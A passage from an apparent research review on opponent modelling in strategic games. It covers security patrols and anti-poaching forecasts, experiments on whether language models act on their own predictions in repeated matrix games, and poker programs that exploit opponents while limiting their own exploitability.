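Predictive reliability, the share of successes over all combinations, was 22% to 24% in the network game, depending on the error measure. Ford and colleagues ran the same analysis on data from a 24-target version of the earlier single-target game and found a reliability of 91% with the largest error and 85% with the average error.

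They ruled out a shortage of data as the explanation, because the models' errors had mostly levelled off after 33 training choices. The variety of the data seemed to matter more. The cautious patrol often protected every route to a destination equally, so attackers had only 50 distinct combinations of risk and reward to choose from across all the networks. The patrol that supplied the second set of training data offered 86, and models trained on that set had twice the predictive reliability. This makes sense because people who face identical options reveal nothing about how they trade risk against reward.

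### How much the percentages show

The gap between 91% and 23% exaggerates the difference between the games. The single-target analysis compared only two models, plain quantal response and the weighted model. A correlation between two points is always +1 or −1, so unrelated errors and payoffs would score about 50%. The comparison covered 11 rounds with three sets of test data each, but the payoffs in a round were the same for all three, so there were at most 11 independent comparisons. The weighted model predicted better and its patrols earned more, so the 91% mostly reflects one model repeatedly beating the other at both tasks.

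The network analysis compared three or six models at a time, depending on how many the exclusion rule removed. With normally distributed noise, a correlation below −0.70 happens by chance about 6% of the time with six models and about 25% of the time with three. Over the eight sets of test data, this chance rate averages about 11%, roughly half the observed rate of 22% to 24%. Prediction error carried some information about payoff in the network game, but far too little to use for choosing a patrol.

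The same problem affects the finding about varied data. Ford and colleagues had four models trained on the cautious patrol's data and three trained on the varied data. Applying the exclusion rule within each set leaves three or four models to compare in the first and two or three in the second. Chance alone would then produce about 21% and 36%, so much of the doubling could come from comparing fewer models. The comparison also uses only two training sets, which may differ in other ways. The argument for varied data is still plausible, and a defender who controls the patrols can collect such data deliberately. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) simulates this with a patroller who infers what a poacher values from the poacher's quantal-response choices and can change later patrols to learn more.

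Sampling noise would also make any real link look weaker. Each group had about 50 people, so the measured payoff of a patrol on one network was an average of about 50 choices. The low figure may partly reflect the difficulty of ranking similar patrols with so few attackers. A security agency with little data would face the same practical difficulty whether the low figure came from noise or from a weak link.

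### Training for payoff

If accuracy is a poor guide, the defender can instead train the model of the attacker to produce good patrols. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why this might work. A defender has one guard and three targets that matter equally to her, but a rational attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The best patrol guards each of the first two half the time and never guards the third. A defender who estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 chooses the same patrol. An estimate of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 is closer to the truth on every target, but it puts the guard on the third target 26% of the time. The attacker then strikes one of the other two and succeeds 63% of the time instead of 50%.

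Perrault and colleagues' method computes the patrol that follows from the current model, estimates the defender's payoff from that patrol, and adjusts the model to increase that payoff. Estimating the payoff of a new patrol is difficult because past data show only how attackers reacted to past patrols. The researchers therefore separate the effect of guarding, which they treat as known, from the attractiveness of each target, which they estimate from how often people attacked it.

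The researchers tested the method on recorded choices from the single-target game. It usually earned more than a model trained for accuracy, by up to 33% with eight targets and 66% with 24, even though its log loss was 2% to 20% worse. In simulations, its errors were smaller on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger on the others. The accuracy-trained model caught up in simulations as data grew, but not on the human data. Nobody played against the new patrols, so the researchers estimated the payoffs with a weighted model fitted to the recorded attacks. The results depend on that model being right about how people react to guards.

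*Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to networks. Training for payoff gave lower regret than training for accuracy, and the advantage grew with network size and noise in the data. The attackers were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the method would fix the weak link that Ford and colleagues found with people.

Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, found a similar mismatch when the defender predicts the location of what needs protecting. On tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.110 and a defender payoff of −0.831, while the model with the best payoff, −0.173, had an error of 0.458. They also prove that in some games a player does better with a false prediction of such facts than with a true one. That can't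 happen with a model that gives the true attack probabilities for every possible patrol, because the patrol with the highest calculated payoff is then also the best one in reality.

### Rangers and poachers

Wildlife parks provide the main field evidence. A system called PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) divides a park into one-kilometre squares and uses past patrol records to estimate how likely rangers are to find snares or other signs of poaching in each. It then plans patrol routes to maximise expected finds and can discount squares where the forecast is uncertain.

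In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues tested the forecasts in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They sent rangers to rarely patrolled areas without telling them which ones the model rated high, medium or low risk. The table gives the results of three of the four trials.

| Trial | Measure | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
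|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | Squares with poaching | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| | Per 10 km patrolled | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | Squares with poaching | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| | Per 10 km patrolled | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | Squares with poaching | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| | Per 10 km patrolled | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

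In every trial, rangers found poaching in a larger share of the high-risk squares. But in Murchison Falls they also walked further in each of those squares, and longer patrols find more snares. Per kilometre, the high-risk squares had no advantage in the first trial. The evidence from Srepok is stronger, because rangers covered similar distances in all three groups there. In an earlier eight-month trial in 27 areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where the model predicted high risk, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). Xu and colleagues point out that the model had rated only 9% of those areas as high-risk.

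These trials tested PAWS's forecasts but not its patrol routes, since none compared parks or areas that used the routes with similar ones that didn't. Rangers in Srepok removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. That is encouraging, but the number of rangers there had more than doubled since 2016, and the test sent them to places they rarely visited.

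Finding more snares also doesn't necessarily reduce poaching, because poachers react to patrols. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, analysed seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. More patrolling in a square was associated with less poaching there in the following period, but more patrolling in neighbouring squares with more, which suggests that some poachers move to nearby squares. A forecast based on old records partly describes how poachers responded to past patrols, so it can become less accurate once rangers act on it. The researchers therefore plan patrols that keep regret low across a range of possible poacher behaviour. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) also plans for errors in a learned model of poachers.

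Researchers still judge newer forecasting models mainly on accuracy. The model in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for snares that rangers missed and improves on the best rival method's score by 7.0% in Murchison Falls and 10.2% in Queen Elizabeth National Park. The score measures how well a model ranks squares by risk in past records. The study left field pilots for future work, so it is unknown whether the improvement would save any animals.

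## Repeated matrix games: predicting a move and responding to it

In security games, a computer program finds the best patrol against each forecast. Most players have to choose their own response, and they may predict well but still choose badly. Researchers have studied how players respond to their predictions mainly in repeated matrix games, where the same two players choose at the same time from a few actions over many rounds, and a table gives the payoffs for each combination. Most recent experiments use language models as players. A researcher can ask a model for its prediction in a separate query that doesn't affect its move, which is impossible with a person.

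### Two formulas

Riemer and colleagues give a formula for each side of their distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. The literal side is a prediction error:

literal error = D(φ(actual moves), φ(predicted moves))

The function φ converts moves into whatever the researcher wants to predict, such as the moves themselves, a longer plan or an intention, and D measures the distance between prediction and truth. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. The literal error is therefore 100% minus move-matching accuracy.

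The functional side is regret:

functional regret = sum over all rounds of (payoff from the best strategy − payoff obtained)

Dividing total regret by the number of rounds gives regret per round. The best strategy is the one that earns the most over the whole match against this particular partner, and it can differ from the best reply to the partner's next move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Defecting earns more in the current round but leads the partner to defect in the next, so a player has to predict the partner's reactions as well as its next move.

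Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If this regret is low but the model's own regret is high, its predictions were good enough to play well, but it did not use them.

### A partner that never changes

The main experiment used models released in 2023, and newer models behave differently. Each model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A simple learning program, included for comparison, counts the partner's past moves and tracks which of its own moves have worked. The table also includes two later variants.

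| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Mixtral, shown its own prediction before moving | 92.0% | 0.643 | 0.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Random play has a regret of 1 against this partner, so Llama 2 played almost as if it had learned nothing. Mixtral earned about 46 of a possible 100 points and would have earned about 95 if it had responded to its own predictions.

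The comparison slightly overstates the quality of the predictions, because Riemer and colleagues asked for them after the model had produced its own move for the round, which improved accuracy. When they asked beforehand, Mixtral's accuracy was 92.0%, and acting on its predictions would have led to a regret of 0.12 per round, still far below its actual regret.

Predicting the partner's move is easier for a language model than responding to it, because the record of play is text with an obvious pattern and these models learn by continuing text. Choosing paper also requires combining the pattern with the payoffs. The versions of Llama 2 that Meta trained further to follow instructions predicted the partner less accurately but tended to play slightly better. Riemer and colleagues suggest that this training favours decision making at the expense of the ability to continue text.

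### Telling the model what the partner will do

If a model doesn't use its predictions, an obvious remedy is to have it state them before it chooses a move. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, using the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. A fair solution is to alternate. GPT-4 did not adapt to a partner who alternated until the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move first. The same prompt improved scores and coordination when GPT-4 played with people.

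Predicting first helped less in the experiments by Riemer and colleagues. When they asked Mixtral only for its move in a question-and-answer format, its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.88. Giving it its own prediction first lowered this to 0.64, but a player who acted on the same predictions would have had a regret of only 0.12. The effect also varies between newer models. In the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, a format that asks for a prediction first helped GPT-5.4 in one role and badly hurt Qwen2.5-32B against one opponent.

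Riemer and colleagues then removed the need to predict by telling Llama 3 70B which move the partner was about to make. The model's regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The simple learning program had a regret of 0.08, although it started without knowing the payoffs or the partner's strategy.

In two further variants, deleting the payoff table from the prompt lowered the regret to 0.10, while deleting the history of earlier rounds raised it to 1.28, which is worse than choosing at random. A player who knows the payoffs and the partner's next move doesn't need the history, but Llama apparently relied on it because it couldn't reliably work out the winning reply from the table.

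In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model had a regret of 0.84 when told the partner's move, but regret is harder to interpret there than in rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy against a partner who never changes is always to defect, so a model inclined to cooperate accumulates regret even if it understands the game perfectly.

### Playing well without predicting well

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, played rock-paper-scissors almost perfectly against a partner who never changed, but predicted only 64% of the partner's moves. Replying to those predictions would have produced a regret of 0.54 a round, seven times its actual regret.

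Riemer and colleagues call this result puzzling and wonder whether training for reasoning damages prediction. A simpler explanation is that a player can win by repeating whatever has been winning. For example, a player who has won ten rounds in a row with paper can play it again without predicting the partner's next move.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the model's results against a partner who copies its previous move. In rock-paper-scissors, repeating a move against such a partner only produces ties, and the model's regret rose to 0.91, close to that of random play. In the Battle of the Sexes, repeating a preferred option works well because the partner follows, and the model's regret was 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma, repeated defection leads to mutual defection, and the model's regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the learning program, even though the model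 correctly predicted 89% of the partner's moves.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied games where each player has two actions and found a similar gap between identifying an opponent and responding well. They told models that the opponent was one of two types and varied how hard it was to work out which. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the probability that each type would choose each action. In the hardest, it gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to derive how each type would play and compare that with the opponent's past moves. Accuracy at identifying the type fell from above 75% for the larger models to near chance in some cases. But the larger models chose the best reply most often in the hardest version. The researchers suggest that the models responded directly to the past moves and their own payoffs without settling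 on a type. Measuring only the replies might therefore have overstated how well these models understood their opponent.

### Inferring how deeply an opponent reasons

Some opponents are hard to predict because they are also trying to predict the other player. In the level-k model from economics, a level-0 player ignores the other side, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games in which almost every level up to 10 leads to a different move, so that one move reveals the player's level.

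In one of these games, both players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. A level 0 player asks for 70, a level 1 player for 68, a level 2 player for 66, and so on. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B played against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one set of tests, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, with one of three amounts of random variation.

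When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped reasoning one level too early, though its individual steps were correct. Another model, which did not see the right answers, read the players' written reasoning and extracted the move each player expected from its opponent. These expectations closely matched the players' own moves at every level, so the models were acting on what they wrote.

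Results with past moves varied much more, even in the tests with the least random variation:

| Game | Correct move, opponent described | Correct move, 30 past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Much of the drop in the last row probably comes from how accuracy is scored, not from a failure to read the opponent. Each player asks for 1 to 20 points. If the requests add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less earns 80% of that request and the other earns nothing. Only the reply to the opponent's ideal move counts as correct. For a level-2 opponent that move is 18, so the correct reply is 17. But because of random variation, only about 43% of the opponent's actual moves are 18. Against the actual mix of moves,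 asking for 17 earns 5.8 points on average and asking for 14 earns 10.0. A model that replied sensibly to the moves it saw would get zero for accuracy. In the game with requests from 50 to 70, the bonus of 24 keeps most of the recorded moves on a single number, and accuracy there was high.

The study includes a clear case of models failing to act on a correct belief. Against the most sophisticated opponents, the models that were shown past moves identified the opponent's level almost exactly. The best reply was then at the far end of the range, for example 50 in the first game, but in 64 of 80 trials these models played the level-0 move instead.

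### Watching a game and explaining a move

An observer has no move to choose, so it can concentrate on prediction. In *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), three language models watched 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two programs and tried to identify both strategies from a list of 19. OpenAI's o3 named both correctly in 57.5% of rounds when one program favoured rock and the other always made the same move, and in 41.5% when both mixed their moves in fixed proportions. Claude 3.7 named both correctly in 21.5% and 0% of rounds, and GPT-4o-mini did so in none.

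All three models failed when one program played at random and the other based each move on its opponent's last one. The best score was 1%, or two rounds out of 200. The second program's moves were evenly spread because it was reacting to random moves, so counting them did not help predict the next one. An observer had to compare each of its moves with the opponent's previous move. The models never played these games, so the study cannot show whether watching produces better predictions than playing.

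A model's written reasons may also be evidence of how it sees its opponent. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between well-known strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and required the models to give a reason before each move. From nearly 32,000 of these explanations, the researchers conclude that models consider the opponent's likely strategy and that this reasoning affects their decisions.

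A model can mention its opponent in an explanation and still misread the opponent's strategy, as one of the paper's examples shows. Gemini was playing against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and defects only in response to a defection, and not every time. Before the fourth move, Gemini noted that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, concluded that it would probably defect again, and defected. Under the opponent's rules, both defections must have been responses to Gemini's own. If Gemini had also defected in the third round, its prediction was probably right, but it missed that cooperating would lead the opponent to cooperate again. With a 25% chance of the match ending after each round, cooperating from then on would have earned about 9 points on average and defecting about 6.

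Zhang and Sarkar counted how often models wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. When the models had to work from past moves, the share of trials where they did this ranged from 6% for Sonnet to 66% for DeepSeek. All four models were more accurate in those trials than in the others (for example, 40% against 19% for Sonnet and 21% against 10% for DeepSeek). The reasoning may not have caused the better moves, since models may write this way more often in games they find easier.

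### Does the gap persist in the models of 2026?

Sobotka and colleagues had three open-weight language models, whose internals anyone can inspect, play two-action games against opponents with a fixed mix of moves. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate the opponent's strategy from each language model's internal activity, then calculated what the best reply to that estimate would have earned. In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the language model's own play.

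That percentage makes the gap sound larger than it is. A model that gives even a small probability to the worse action does slightly worse than the best reply, so nearly every game counts as a shortfall. Repeating the comparison with each model's most likely action led to the same conclusion. The size of the loss is more informative: Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and replying to its own internal estimate would have recovered 96% of the rest.

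Part of the problem was a labeling bias unrelated to strategy. Llama usually chose the best reply when it was labeled "A", but did so much less reliably when it was labeled "B". Stating Llama's estimate of the opponent in the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that don't need access to a model's internals with newer commercial models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, mostly lost the preference for a label. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning first. Replying to its own stated prediction would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials in two-action games, but in 28.1% with three actions. This is the most direct evidence that the gap has narrowed but not closed, though it comes from a small model and the paper doesn't report the same comparison for GPT-5 or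 Sonnet.

The larger GPT-5.4 mainly had difficulty forming the prediction. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, opponents constantly updated their beliefs about the other player. When GPT-5.4 received the exact rules for these updates, it reproduced the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions. Its own estimates of the opponent's beliefs were worse than always answering 50%, but it chose far better when it received the true beliefs. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also came close to the best reply in betting games when they knew the opponent's strategy. Mixtral, by contrast, could predict a simple partner but not respond to it.

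Tasks outside matrix games are harder for current models. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated household where each agent knows different things and can send few messages. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure requires success in all three attempts and the second is an average over single attempts. The researchers also built the hard set largely from examples that current models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini Pro did better on the tasks than on the questions, completing 39% of tasks and answering 28% of questions correctly.

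Stronger models have appeared since these tests. The evidence so far suggests that models reliably turn a good prediction into a good reply when there are two actions and the opponent is simple, and less reliably as the number of actions grows.

### Do people act on their own predictions?

Riemer and colleagues argue that testing prediction alone is reasonable for people, because people apply their predictions when they choose a move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls models' failure to do this a "knowing-doing gap", repeats their example of a person who notices that the opponent always plays rock and switches to paper. Most people would surely switch, but when economists have asked people for both predictions and moves in less obvious games, the moves often didn't fit the predictions.

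Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had people play a two-action game for 60 rounds in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Before choosing, they stated how likely the opponent was to make each move, and a scoring rule rewarded accuracy. Their moves were the best reply to their own stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

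Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less consistency. Their participants played 14 different games with three actions per player and did not learn the results between games. Only about half of their moves were best replies to their stated beliefs, compared with the third expected from random choice. The researchers concluded that people pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they predict than when they choose. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting and responding in language models.

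The human experiments are harder than the one with the constant partner. Nyarko and Schotter's game has an equilibrium in which both players mix their actions. A player who expects something close to that mix has nearly the same expected payoff from either action, so choosing the worse one makes little difference. Against the constant partner, Mixtral was choosing between a certain win, a tie and a loss. People's inconsistent choices therefore don't excuse the early models, but they do undermine the idea that a person's prediction score shows how well that person will play. Zhu and colleagues' finding about how hard it is for people to pick their own best reply supports this.

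A better comparison would give more weight to mistakes that lose more payoff. The quantal response model does this through λ, which measures how strongly payoffs guide choices. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) cites human values between 1.0 and 2.5 from earlier experiments and estimates 0.05 to 1.10 for language models in its own games. When one of two actions pays one unit more, a player with a λ of 1.0 chooses it 73% of the time and a player with a λ of 2.5 chooses it 92% of the time. At 0.05 the choice is nearly random. The two ranges come from different games, and λ depends on the units of payoff, so the comparison is rough. The estimates also assume that players know how their opponents behave on average, so a language model that predicts wrongly but replies perfectly to its predictions would still get a low λ.

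## Poker and other betting games: modelling and exploiting an opponent

Poker players see each other's bets but often never see the cards behind them, whereas players in a repeated matrix game can see everything the other side has done. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear on the table over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other side's bet) or raise it. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the best hand wins the pot, which is all the money bet. A player with a weak hand can also win by bluffing, or betting in the hope that the other side folds.

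Poker is the hardest case for measuring skill by how well players predict their opponents. The best programs have beaten professionals without forecasting what any particular opponent would do. Good players also randomise, so even a perfect model of them would often guess wrong. Some forecasts of an opponent's cards can't be scored, because the cards usually stay hidden when someone folds. The opponent's next bet is always public, but researchers also want to know what players infer about the cards. Sobotka and colleagues, for instance, had language models name the card an opponent most likely held in a three-player betting game with a deck of 20.

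### Beating professionals without modelling them

In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals. In no-limit games, players can bet any amount they have. Libratus beat each of them and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand, and players measure winnings in it.

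Libratus, the program Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, first computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game through self-play. During a hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Its designers largely avoided exploiting opponents' mistakes, because doing so usually makes a program exploitable too.

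Libratus learned about gaps in its strategy from the bets of its four professional opponents, who were searching for those gaps. Each night it picked out bet sizes that they had used often and that its strategy covered poorly, and computed replies to those sizes. These replies worked against any opponent and didn't depend on what the four professionals would do next. In a riskier variant, Libratus prepared for an opponent who always used one particular bet size, but it relied on the result only if the opponent used that size most of the time.

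Brown and Sandholm (2019) later built Pluribus, which plays against five opponents at once. With that many players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. They illustrate why with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Spacing out evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, and players who each pick one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced. In theory, then, a player has more reason to predict the others at a six-person table than in a two-player game.

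Pluribus beat professional poker players with a fixed strategy that does not adapt to what it observes. When it looks ahead, it considers that the other players might lean towards folding, calling or raising, and it considers the same possibilities for every opponent. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, and 3.2 when five copies of it played against one professional. Brown told the magazine that it wins even when the professionals have time to study its strategy and adapt.

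A player can therefore reach the top of the game without predicting any particular opponent. But an equilibrium strategy doesn't adjust to its opponents to win more from them. Brown and Sandholm accept this because, outside small games, the methods that existed in 2019 needed too many hands of data to exploit opponents as well as people do.

### What a forecast is worth in a single call

Suppose the opponent bets an amount equal to the pot in the last round. The player who must respond has a hand that beats any bluff and loses to everything else. Calling costs one pot if the opponent has a good hand, and wins two (the original pot and the opponent's bet) if the opponent is bluffing. With b as the chance of a bluff, the expected gain from calling instead of folding is

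2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 pots

The player should call if b is above one third. The table shows what different forecasts cost. Extra log loss is the forecast's average log loss minus that of the true probability.

| Forecast of a bluff | True chance | Decision | Cost of the decision | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | call | 0 | 0 |
| 34% | 60% | call | 0 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 60% | fold | 0.80 pots | 0.19 |
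| 35% | 35% | call | 0 | 0 |
| 32% | 35% | fold | 0.05 pots | 0.002 |

Against an opponent who bluffs 60% of the time, forecasts of 34% and 60% both lead to a call and the same winnings. A forecast of 30% is only slightly worse than 34% by log loss, but it leads to a fold, which costs 0.8 pots. Forecasts of 32% and 35% fall on opposite sides of the one-third threshold for calling, but the wrong decision costs little if the true chance of a bluff is also close to one third. A wrong decision costs more the further the true chance is from the threshold.

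The threshold for calling depends on the size of the bet. Calling a bet of half the pot makes money on average if the chance of a bluff is above 25%, and calling a bet of twice the pot does if the chance is above 40%. A player who faces many bet sizes needs forecasts that fall on the right side of many thresholds. Winnings over a long session should therefore follow a probability score more closely than the result of any single call does.

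In a simple game of this kind, an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy bluffs on a third of their pot-sized bets. Calling and folding then earn the same on average, so even knowing the opponent's strategy perfectly does not increase a player's winnings. Forecasts help only against opponents who bluff too much or too little.

### Inferring a strategy from hidden cards

The player still has to get the forecast from somewhere. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, set out a method based on probability theory. It begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using, and updates these probabilities after every hand:

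new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × chance that this strategy would have produced the observed hand

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand and always bets the pot with a winning one. A cautious opponent bluffs with 20% of losing hands, and a wild one bluffs with 80%. At first, the player thinks each type is equally likely. The opponent bets, and what the player learns depends on the response:

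- **The player calls and sees a bluff.** The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the wild type and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the cautious type. The probability that the opponent is wild rises to 80%.
- **The player calls and sees a winning hand.** Both types always bet a winning hand, so the probability stays at 50%.
- **The player folds and sees nothing.** The method adds up the chances over all the cards the opponent could have held, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the wild type and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for the cautious type. The probability that the opponent is wild rises to 60%.

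A player who always folds here can still learn from how often the opponent bets, but learns more on average by calling and seeing the cards. When the types are equally likely, a third of the bets are bluffs, so calling breaks even and the extra information is free.

Folding can also keep a program from correcting its model of an opponent. Southey and colleagues saw this in an earlier program that relied on observed frequencies without a prior. The program could wrongly estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand, and then fold so often that the cards that would have corrected the estimate were never revealed.

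Real poker has far more than two possible strategies. In Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, Southey and colleagues gave the opponent separate probabilities of folding, calling and raising in every situation. This doesn't work in Texas hold'em, where a player almost never meets the same situation twice, so there they used an expert's model with a few parameters, such as how often the opponent bluffs compared with the equilibrium. With this model, seeing one bluff changes the forecast for many other situations.

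Researchers have compared several ways to act on updated probabilities about an opponent's strategy. A player can choose the strategy with the best average result against all the opponent's possible strategies, weighted by probability, or the best response to the most probable one. A player can also use Thompson sampling, which draws one of the opponent's possible strategies at random according to the probabilities and plays the best response to it. Because Thompson sampling sometimes tests less probable strategies, it is less likely to settle on a wrong belief.

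Over 200 hands of Leduc hold'em, all these methods won more than equilibrium play and more than the earlier program. But the researchers drew the opponents from the same prior that the method assumed, the best possible case for it. The programs also chose among only 1,000 sampled strategies. Against an equilibrium player, one strategy dominated the rest within 20 hands, and a larger sample would have slowed this. In Texas hold'em, the method did about as well as the earlier program. The researchers also assumed that the opponent's strategy never changes, which they call unrealistic.

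*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* later gave an exact way to compute the best response for one common type of prior. It left for future work the case where the opponent's cards are revealed only some of the time, as in ordinary poker.

### Exploiting without becoming exploitable

A player who is sure that the opponent is wild should always call, but this gives the opponent a reason to stop bluffing. The table shows the average winnings, in pots, of different calling policies in the example hand. The worst case is an opponent who knows the policy and bluffs at the rate that minimizes these winnings.

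| Policy | Against the wild type | Against the cautious type | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Call three times in four | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Call half the time (equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always fold | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

The equilibrium policy earns the same against everyone. Compared with it, always calling gains 0.15 against a wild opponent but risks losing 0.25 against one who has worked out that the player always calls. If these are the only two possibilities, always calling is better only when the player is more than 62.5% sure that the opponent is wild.

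*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) describes a general way to hedge, called restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. The solution is the equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1. In the example, it jumps from calling half the time to always calling when p passes 0.625. In a game with many decisions, a player can exploit the opponent in some situations and stay safe in others. Ponsen and colleagues developed a faster version and found that its strategies won more from flawed opponents than equilibrium play did.

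The choice of p reflects how reliable the player expects the opponent model to be. A player with a good model and too much confidence in it can lose more than one with a cruder model and a sensible p. Log loss would detect this overconfidence, but move-matching accuracy would not.

Safe exploitation is stricter, requiring that the player still expect at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. In the example, any departure from calling half the time fails this requirement in a single hand. The player can depart safely only after the opponent has made a mistake that raises the player's expected payoff, such as failing to bet a winning hand. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that such methods have worked in small games, where players typically know the exact equilibrium. Programs have only an approximate equilibrium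 for full no-limit hold'em, so Jeary and Turrini weaken the guarantee to the approximate strategy's worst-case payoff.

Experiments for Libratus show how dangerous even a reasonable assumption about the opponent can be. Earlier programs that recalculated their strategy during a hand assumed that the opponent had followed the program's own plan up to that point. Brown and Sandholm compared this with their safer method, which makes sure that no hand the opponent might hold does better than under the original plan, as far as the program can estimate. They measured exploitability in three smaller versions of poker, here in big blinds per 100 hands:

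| Game | No recalculation | Assuming the opponent followed the plan | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two rounds | 9.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Large, two rounds | 4.1 | 39.7 | 1.0 |
| Three rounds | 34.6 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

The assumption gave the best result in one game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in another, and there was no way to tell from the assumption itself which would happen.

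### Programs that learn to exploit

More recent programs learn from experience when to depart from equilibrium play. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network whose input is the current hand and a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against copies of itself and against simple programs with obvious weaknesses, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

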